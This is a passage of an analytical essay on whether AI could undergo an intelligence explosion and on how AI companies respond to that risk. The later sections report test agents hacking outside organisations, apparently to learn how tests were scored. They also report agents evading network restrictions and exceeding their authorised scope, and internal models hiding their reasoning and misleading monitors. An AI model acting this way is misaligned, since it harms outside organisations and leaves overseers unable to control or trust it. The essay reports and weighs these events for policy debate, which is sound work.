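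2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the process would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good added that this machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. The argument has therefore included a warning from the start, though Good said little about how to ensure the machine would be docile.

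The third step is fairly safe. If people managed to design the machine, something much better than people at designing machines should be able to improve on it. The fourth step needs an extra assumption about the size of the improvements. Suppose the machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, the successor manages an improvement of 5 per cent, the next one 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine is better than the last, but none is more than 22 per cent better than the first.

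The philosopher David Chalmers supplied an assumption in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He uses "AI" for a machine at the human level, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.
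4. There will therefore be AI++ within centuries.

Chalmers qualifies every line of his argument with "absent defeaters", which include disasters, deliberate prevention and a lack of interest in building such machines. Unlike Vinge, who thought the singularity was unavoidable, he allows that people could stop it.

He defends the third premise with what he calls the proportionality thesis, that any gain in intelligence brings a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. A machine 10 per cent more intelligent could then design a successor at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. Seventy-three such steps would multiply intelligence a thousandfold, though the thesis leaves open how long each step would take.

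### Thorstad's five objections

Many critics of the singularity deny that machines will reach human intelligence any time soon. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that they may, but disputes advocates' claim that machine intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by several orders of magnitude.

Thorstad begins with the burden of proof. Intelligence that grew by 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. In a model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, it does so in 17.9 months and becomes infinite a few days later. Thorstad thinks growth like this is so improbable to begin with that advocates need very good evidence for it, and that showing that it is possible isn't enough.

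Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced over forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. His main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Sustaining that rate from 1971 to 2014 took an eighteen-fold increase in research effort. He doesn't expect AI researchers to escape the problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder for any researcher to make.

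He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the remaining tenth, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Improving hardware, for example, involves mines, factories and power supplies that nobody can speed up a thousandfold overnight. The arithmetic is correct, but a tenfold speedup would still fit a decade of AI progress into a year.

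Physical limits are a further obstacle. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat if engineers push too much energy through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Thorstad infers that any route to better AI will eventually meet limits like these. Believers in an explosion mostly agree. As with Modis's S-curves, the question is how far AI can improve before it reaches those limits, which we can't work out from the width of a transistor.

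Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which he reasonably finds hard to believe. He also cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration.

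Whether progress counts as linear depends heavily on the scale used to measure it. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, and every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so when a rating rises linearly, the odds of winning rise exponentially. Nobody knows which scale matters for designing AI, so these results don't show that progress would be slow, only that advocates can't infer gains in intelligence directly from gains in chip speed.

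### Thorstad on Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, who designed a computer, while an average person designed nothing important. He argues that a fairly small difference in design ability led to this very large difference in what they designed. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it can't show that the thesis holds through dozens of rounds of improvement. He adds that Chalmers treats intelligence as if it were design ability, though some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing and still couldn't have designed a computer.

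Both replies seem right, and they leave Chalmers's third premise with little support. But Chalmers allows decades for the explosion, so objections to one lasting months or days are weaker against him than against Bostrom.

Bostrom (2014) writes the speed of progress as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. A machine's intelligence *I* grows at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. If optimisation power rises in proportion to *I* and recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, the rate is proportional to *I*², which gives hyperbolic growth.

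Thorstad finds five reasons in Bostrom's book for expecting low recalcitrance. Three are plausible ways to improve an AI: tidying a computer emulation of a brain, training on more data, and buying better hardware. Thorstad objects that none would obviously keep producing gains for long enough. The other two are that one clever insight might produce superintelligence, and that an AI might become good enough at general reasoning to improve itself rapidly. He says these only restate the hope they are meant to justify.

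To argue that recalcitrance falls, Bostrom supposes that capacity has been doubling every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that effort was far from constant, since the doubling required an eighteen-fold increase in chip research, and that transistor counts are a poor measure of intelligence. Thorstad has found a real error in Bostrom's case, but it doesn't settle whether an explosion is possible, because automated research would also increase effort. An explosion would depend on whether effort grew fast enough to make up for harder problems.

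### A model of the feedback loop

Economists have a standard equation for this. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes it from work that Charles Jones published in 1995 on economic growth. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling *A* lets the same chips do twice as much work. Let *L* be the amount of research labour. Then

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is the return to labour, which is less than 1 if extra researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, so the equation already includes the effect that Thorstad illustrates with his fishing pond.

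Now suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Twice as efficient software means twice as many AI researchers, so labour is *C* × *A*, where *C* is the amount of computing power. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The percentage growth rate of *A* is therefore proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls as the software improves. Researchers usually state the condition for an explosion as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β.

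Each time *A* doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^−(λ−β) times as long. If λ − β = 0.2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, so the second takes 10.4 months and the third 9.1. Infinitely many doublings would then take 12 / (1 − 0.8706), or about 93 months (7.7 years), in total. If λ − β = −0.2 instead, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, so the second takes 13.8 months, the third takes 15.8, and the total time grows without limit.

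| λ − β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 years | Infinite after 7.7 years |
| 0 | 1 | 10 years | Exponential |
| −0.2 | 1.15 | 20.2 years | Slows down but never stops |

Ten doublings improve the software about a thousandfold. The sign of λ − β makes an infinite difference in the long run, but those ten doublings take six years with one sign and twenty with the other.

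Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. Something the model omits must become important before the time at which it predicts infinity. He also points out that the model describes a growing supply of AI labour, not growing intelligence. This avoids Thorstad's complaint about measuring intelligence, but a million copies of a competent researcher may never have the idea that one genius would. Ord treats the model as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making themselves cleverer.

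### Estimates of *r*

Comparing the growth rates of research effort and efficiency gives a rough estimate of *r*. When progress is steady, the extra labour exactly offsets the extra difficulty, and efficiency doubles *r* times for each doubling of research effort. If effort doubles once while efficiency doubles three times, *r* is 3.

For Moore's law, *r* is roughly 5. Effort rose eighteen-fold, a little over four doublings, while transistor counts doubled about 21 times from 1971 to 2014. Thorstad's main example of declining research productivity is therefore well above the threshold for an explosion. A feedback loop would have required better chips to automatically supply more engineers. They did not, so chip-making did not explode. His evidence shows that research gets harder, which β already accounts for, but not that it gets harder fast enough to prevent an explosion.

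William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 for technology across the whole economy in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). These values give an *r* of about 0.3, which is far too low for an explosion, so it matters a great deal whether AI software behaves more like chips or like the economy as a whole.

The most prominent recent estimate for AI is in a September 2026 paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The paper uses "intelligence explosion" for an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Its co-authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. It cites Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of *r*, based on historical data from three subfields of AI research,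 were between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and no other bottleneck emerged, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

Li and colleagues, who built their random-timing model on this work, give its central values as λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39 and λ − β is 0.39. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the growth rate in the model becomes infinite after 19 months. The rate is inversely proportional to the time left, so it reaches ten times its starting value when nine-tenths of the time has passed, at about 17 months, which is the year and a half mentioned earlier.

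By then the software would be more than 350 times as efficient as at the start. The forecast therefore requires *r* to stay high through eight or nine doublings, the kind of sustained growth that Thorstad says advocates must argue for. This is a weaker assumption than the one he attacks, but past data can't guarantee that it will hold. Chan and colleagues also accept that physical limits would eventually slow the process.

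The value of 1.40 for λ is also odd, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Ord's version of the model caps λ at 1 because researchers get in one another's way. The data may determine the ratio *r* better than either number alone. If λ were 1 and *r* were unchanged, an explosion would still happen, but the infinite point would come about a third later.

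A more serious worry is that AI companies bought far more computing power each year during the period the historical data cover. If some of the progress attributed to researchers came from that computing power, the estimates of *r* are too high for a world in which only the number of researchers grows.

### Chips, data and time

Researchers test ideas about AI by running experiments on expensive chips. Automation might give a company a thousand times as many researchers, but they would have to share the same chips. If experiments matter as much as ideas, most of the new researchers would spend their time waiting for chips.

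In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on leading AI companies to test whether labour can substitute for computing power or whether research needs both to grow together. The data suggest that researchers can make up for scarce chips if useful experiments can stay small, but that a software explosion can't happen if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and think it unclear which assumption about experiments is true. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, but researchers already predict some results from very small ones.

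Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* suggests another way around the problem. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips might run more and more experiments as the software improves. This would help, but it assumes that researchers won't use all the savings for larger experiments, which they have often done.

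Chan and colleagues also suggest, as a thought experiment, that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if companies had a tenth as many researchers. That's plausible, but it doesn't follow that ten times as many would speed up progress to a similar degree, because other resources could run short.

Data might also run short. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, companies have partly avoided this limit by having models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. This method suits AI research fairly well, because an AI agent can change some code, run it and see whether the result improves. It is less suited to biology, where feedback comes from slow and noisy experiments.

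The remaining constraint is time, since a large training run can take three months or more. Ord shows that growth can't reach infinity in finite time unless the "generation time", the time between one AI and its improved successor, shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each generation takes three months, there are only four a year, however large the gain from each.

But the absence of a mathematical singularity is less reassuring than it sounds, because growth can still be extremely fast without one. Ord describes a family of growth curves that are faster than any exponential but never become infinite. The simplest follows dA/dt = A log A, and on that curve the logarithm of *A* grows exponentially. Li and colleagues find something similar when they add a fixed delay between an improvement and its use. With their values and a three-month delay, growth never becomes infinite, but people living through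 it would probably still call it an explosion, because in the long run the total number of doublings rises by nearly 40 per cent every three months.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) makes a related argument that the time physical experiments take limits how much intelligence can speed up discovery. Luuk simulated agents that make discoveries by testing hypotheses. More intelligent agents chose better hypotheses, but each test took the same time for every agent. The best possible agent needed about 9 units of time to finish when tests were quick, as in software, and 902 when each test took a hundred times as long. Luuk assumed that intelligence never shortens a test, so the result illustrates his argument more than it confirms it. He also concedes that the limit is weak in digital fields. It therefore does little to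 slow AI research, but it is a reason to doubt that a new superintelligence could invent Drexler's assemblers in a week.

### AI research by AI in 2026

In November 2025, El Louadi wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that no system had ever shown sustained, autonomous self-improvement. He said that experiments had produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and that human researchers had originated every major advance in design. He also calculated that annual spending on AI research rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6.

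The comparison with MMLU is weak evidence, because scores cannot exceed 100 per cent and leading models were already close to that. His other claims were fair when he made them, but AI has since taken over much more of the work. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. On its R&D Automation Index, the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Chan and colleagues, who cite these figures, add that AI systems working autonomously have found better solutions to an AI safety research problem than human experts did, and that, by some tentative extrapolations, they will be completing months-long research projects by mid-2028.

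Most of these figures come from companies that benefit when people think their products are powerful, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings in its index. Even if the figures are accurate, they measure how much of the work AI does, not how fast the field is moving. By Thorstad's arithmetic about bottlenecks, if AI completed 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times faster. At 80 per cent it would go five times faster, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. Most of the acceleration therefore comes when automation is nearly complete, so a modest speed-up in 2026 is roughly what both sides should expect.

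*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes two interpretations of the same facts. Some observers see the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see ordinary tools, comparable to the spreadsheets that replaced paper. Deciding between them would require knowing whether better AI is making AI improve faster, and by how much. OpenAI has measured 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every human working day, but Li and colleagues caution that this is not an estimate of effective research labour, since nobody knows how much a day of an agent's work is worth.

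Chan and colleagues are more cautious about the loop itself than their title might suggest. They draw on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, to say that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to start an explosion, but that gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. They also note that AI still sometimes cheats on tasks or misrepresents its work, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

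None of this refutes Thorstad, who had already granted that machines might match human intelligence. The evidence now counts against critics who doubted that AI would do research at all, but Thorstad questions what would happen over many further rounds, and there is still no direct evidence about that. However, he also wrote that it was inappropriate to place substantial confidence in the hypothesis, which is harder to maintain for the weaker version that Chan and colleagues defend. That version requires a temporary tenfold acceleration, not minds as far beyond ours as ours are beyond those of mice. Estimates of *r* above 1 are much better evidence for it than Chalmers's remark about Turing was, although the answer to one unresolved question about the size of experiments could overturn them.

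Opinion among researchers has also shifted. Thorstad opens by quoting a panel of the main American association for AI research, which regretted a tendency to dwell on "radical long-term outcomes". Eric Horvitz of Microsoft co-wrote the panel's report, and in 2026 he co-wrote the paper with Chan and colleagues.

### Danger without an explosion

In *Summary*, a short account of Thorstad's paper for the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, Harris notes that doubts about the singularity might naturally lead to doubts about existential risk from AI. Thorstad argues for this link. In the best-known argument for the risk, which he attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, a superintelligence emerges so quickly that one project gains control of the world before anyone can respond. Without an intelligence explosion, Thorstad says, advocates have to work harder to show that one AI could come to dominate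 its rivals, that it would be powerful enough to destroy humanity, and that people need to act now. He points out that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably not cause extinction.

These are reasonable demands, and they considerably weaken the case for one route to catastrophe, but they don't show that the danger is small. In the table above, the software improves a thousandfold in 5.8 years if there is an explosion and in 20.2 years if progress keeps slowing down. Twenty years would give governments and researchers more time to learn from mistakes. It is still a short time in which to learn to control machines a thousand times as efficient, since negotiating a treaty can easily take that long.

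*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, makes a similar point about technology as a whole. It uses parameter values that rule out an explosion, and assumes only that AI research effort keeps growing quickly for a decade after it matches human effort. It still projects more than 300 years' worth of ordinary technological progress in those ten years, which could include new weapons as well as new medicines.

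Oversight can also fall behind without an intelligence explosion. Li and colleagues give an example in which AI capability grows at a steady exponential rate and the share of research effort devoted to oversight approaches 100 per cent. Oversight still falls further behind, because its problems get harder faster than those of capability research. The researchers chose the numbers to show that this could happen, and they warn that their ratio of oversight to capability is only an assumed measure of safety.

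Some dangers do depend heavily on speed. Chan and colleagues expect an explosion to turn a modest lead over rival countries or companies into a decisive one, which could tempt the rivals to strike first. They also observe that a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person, so faster research could help attackers before it helped defenders. Ord adds that if the jumps between models were larger, society would lose the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. People who think an explosion is unlikely can fairly give these dangers less weight, but they have no such reason to discount criminal misuse or AI agents that ignore their instructions. In July 2026, without an intelligence explosion, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

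The speed of an explosion would also affect how much warning people get. Li and colleagues calculate how soon an ideal observer, who sees every new idea as it arrives, could tell that ideas were coming faster and faster. If progress consists of 1 per cent improvements, the observer can tell after about seven months and has about ten months left. If each idea doubles the software's efficiency, the observer can tell after 17 months and has less than two left. Real observers would do worse because they mostly learn about a model when a company announces it.

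Even an unlikely intelligence explosion may deserve attention. Suppose someone gives it a 5 per cent probability and thinks it would carry a one-in-ten chance of human extinction. The combined chance of extinction is one in 200, or an expected loss of 40 million lives in a population of eight billion. A sceptic can object that both numbers are invented, and that any danger can be made to look urgent by combining a made-up probability with a large enough disaster. The objection is fair, but ignoring the danger would require a reason to think the probability extremely small. Thorstad argues that people should lower their confidence in an explosion, but he doesn't say how far.

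Thorstad's argument counts against the promised benefits of the singularity at least as much as against its dangers. He recalls that a young Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute to bring the singularity about sooner, and in 2001 called reaching it as fast as possible the "Interim Meaning of Life". Yudkowsky later became one of the best-known people warning about it. Others have risked more on a good outcome. Companies offer to preserve people's brains until technology can revive or upload them, and Thorstad notes that some people may think a living body preserves better than a dead one. The procedures kill anyone who undergoes them alive, so a person who chose one because the singularity seemed close would be giving up the rest of their life on the strength of a predicted growth rate.

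## AI companies that warn of the danger and keep building

The heads of several leading AI companies take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously and warn publicly that advanced AI could do enormous harm. Critics charge that they fail to act on their own warnings.

Much of the evidence concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has explained his reasoning at length. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was deeply unclear whether human institutions were mature enough to use it.

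### Promises that changed

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan to test models for dangerous capabilities and hold back any that were too risky until safeguards were ready. The policy had an effect in February 2025, when Amodei delayed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet after safety staff warned him that it might help people make biological weapons. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, rivals were rushing out their own models at the time and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared.

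Other commitments didn't last. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic sorted models into safety levels and promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections. By then Anthropic had set capability thresholds for level 4 but had not published the detailed warning signs it had promised. The company replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had changed the system in October 2024.

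In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reason is that pausing while level with a less careful rival may let that rival take the lead. But a company with a large lead can pause without losing much, so what remains of the pledge applies mainly when it is easy to keep.

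### Agents that attacked real organisations

An AI agent is a system that carries out long tasks by itself, using software tools. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, published a *Brief independent investigation* of the attack. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that the main purpose of the attack was apparently to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

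Other companies soon reported incidents of their own, which KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists. On 30 July Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. On 5 August Meta said that its Muse model had hacked another company during a test. On 18 September Google reported that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Ten days later, the research lab Transluce described attempts by agents to hack a Canadian government website. The attempts resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but Transluce could not confidently say that those agents were responsible.

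None of these incidents did serious damage. Critics can argue that the companies had literally lost control of their systems, while defenders can reply that testing is meant to find such failures while they still do little harm. The defenders' argument would be stronger if the companies had always found the failures themselves. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion before OpenAI took responsibility for it, and Google disclosed its incidents four months late, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*.

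### Pauses at OpenAI and alarm among staff

OpenAI responded by pausing training for two weeks and adding security controls, Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* in August. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's own account, says the pause applied to reinforcement learning meant for deployment, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

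In late September OpenAI announced a wider pause, saying it would stop all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident that it had better safeguards. The Associated Press linked this pause to agents that had probed US government websites, while the Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that had evaded network restrictions on 20 September. Days later OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, and KTVU reported that OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns.

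OpenAI did more than talk, since giving up a flagship product is expensive. But it acted after its agents had misbehaved, and a company that stops only after an incident is relying on the first serious failure being small enough to survive.

Some employees wanted more done about the danger. A staff letter called *Pacing the Frontier* gave its name to the idea of slowing AI development without halting it, and Amodei linked to the letter when he took up the phrase in September. On the same day Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on alignment (making AI behave as people intend), wrote that the speed of development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous They Can't Control* (2026) reproduces his post.

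*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. According to IBTimes UK's summary, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, they told Mills that some internal models had concealed how they reached their answers or produced misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Some employees wanted all new training to stop, and some feared that their leaders would put profits before safety. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That is true, but it doesn't answer the employees who want the company not to train the model at all.

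### What Amodei announced and what he proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up AI development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned swarm of agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He asked companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic countries to agree on common limits, and governments to seek coordination with China.

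Amodei also said he had not supported slowing down in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so he thought researchers would have learned little about alignment from the extra time. This is plausible for alignment research but less convincing for security, since a company can improve its protection against theft without having a dangerous model, and Anthropic was still doing that work in late 2026.

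On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law for the most advanced AI companies and described steps that Anthropic had taken on its own. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* emphasised a pause in general releases, while an Associated Press report, published by WPXI as *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, led with a delay in training. Anthropic did both but continued development, and Amodei still calls halting it "both infeasible and undesirable".

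*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the paragraph on training in full. Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety and security are not good enough by January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment.

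| Date | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Anthropic | Release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Almost a week |
| February to June 2026 | Anthropic | General release of its Mythos models | About four months |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for deployment | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Training and tool use of its most capable models | Until it has better safeguards |
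| September 2026 | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No date given |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it detects misuse better |

Two further measures concern recursive self-improvement. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days.

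If a training run takes three months and each model must help build the next, a 14-day wait would cut the number of generations a year from four to about three and a half, and a 90-day wait would cut it to two. The effect would be smaller in practice, because researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime. The legal wait would still slow development noticeably, while the voluntary one is mostly a chance to examine a new model before relying on it.

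### "A less careful rival would do it"

Amodei gives three reasons for not stopping: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, AI can be built safely, and its benefits are great. The first is a form of the race argument, that if a careful company stops, a careless one will build the same thing.

Roger Dearnaley, commenting under StanislavKrym's post, says that Amodei has repeatedly estimated the chance of disaster at between 15 and 25 per cent. He argues that if things have an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic leads and only 60 per cent when someone else does, Anthropic would double the risk from 20 to 40 per cent by stopping alone.

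This follows from the numbers, but they are based on the assumption that Anthropic would win the race. Suppose instead that it is one of three companies equally likely to win, and that each rival carries a 40 per cent risk. If Anthropic stays in, the overall risk is a third of 20 plus two-thirds of 40, or about 33 per cent, which is only 7 points lower than if it leaves. If competition from Anthropic also made its rivals hurry, raising their risk to 50 per cent, the overall risk would be 40 per cent, the same as if Anthropic had left.

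Amodei believes that Anthropic makes its rivals safer. He calls this a "Race to the Top", in which good practices attract talented staff and other companies copy them to compete. If Anthropic's example lowered its rivals' risk to 35 per cent, the overall risk would fall to 30. There is some evidence for this: other companies adopted scaling policies after Anthropic did, and OpenAI matched its promise to admit outside evaluators. But Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*|

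 that this leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, which is a poor trade if even the best practices are inadequate.

The premise that Anthropic is much more careful also needs evidence. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs in late July, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. We can't rank the models from these counts without knowing how many runs each had. But a company whose reason for existing is that its models are safer should be able to show that they are.

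Every company can also make the race argument about its competitors. Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale* reports a post by Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic to hold AI companies to account. Benton says many safety researchers he knows want to do right by the world but feel that their companies are trapped. As they see it, if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may help cause immense harm. The race argument may excuse a company for not stopping alone, but it also gives that company a strong reason to support limits that bind everyone.

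Amodei supports such limits. He writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If he is right, American companies could slow down together by several months and still stay ahead of China. Their lead may be smaller than he thinks, since Freedom Bunker cites one index on which a Chinese model released in November scored 0.6 points below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But that comparison leaves out the stronger models that American companies have not released.

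thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. If he would, his objection to stopping is only about rivals. If he wouldn't, he is relying on his other two reasons, and they have to justify the risk without help from the race.

### Whether safety is achievable

Amodei argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He says good choices can make it very small, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

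Safeguards plainly reduce the harm that current models do, but it doesn't follow that they can make the risk from a superintelligence very small. thezvi points out that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build one safely, or why he expects that he would find out in time if it couldn't.

The promise to stop has the same weakness. Amodei does not say which result would make him stop, and the evidence that ought to change his mind may be hard to recognise. If models learn to hide their reasoning, as Mills's sources say some already have, a more dangerous model might produce more reassuring test results. Anthropic made a more specific pledge earlier but withdrew it.

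None of this shows that safety is unachievable. Companies have had little time to learn from agents as capable as those of 2026, and Amodei is probably right that researchers can learn more from these models than from earlier ones. But not knowing whether safety is achievable is a reason to find out before going ahead.

### The benefits

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he has a personal reason to care about delay. A permanent halt would forgo these benefits, while a one-year pause would mostly postpone them by a year, though people who couldn't wait would still die. The benefits are therefore a strong argument against never building advanced AI, but a much weaker one against building it later. They are also no reason for one particular company to build it, since a patient gains as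 much from a cure that a rival's model discovers.

### Leaders who see no need to slow down

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, drew a different conclusion from the same events. In September, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's own delay as an example. According to Freedom Bunker, he told AI companies to police themselves without waiting for permission or forming a cartel.

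The word "cartel" is an insult with a legal basis. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and Amodei himself thinks companies may need exemptions to coordinate. Zuckerberg is also right that a company can delay a model without waiting for a law. But self-policing works best when the company that takes the risk also bears the losses. If a swarm of agents disabled much of the internet, most of the losses would fall on people who had never bought the product. Meta's own model had already attacked an outside company in August.

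David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, distrusts the warnings. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, quotes him accusing Anthropic of pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wanted rules that would hamper its competitors. Sacks later argued that if Amodei truly believed frontier AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic. The race argument responds directly to this objection, whether or not it succeeds.

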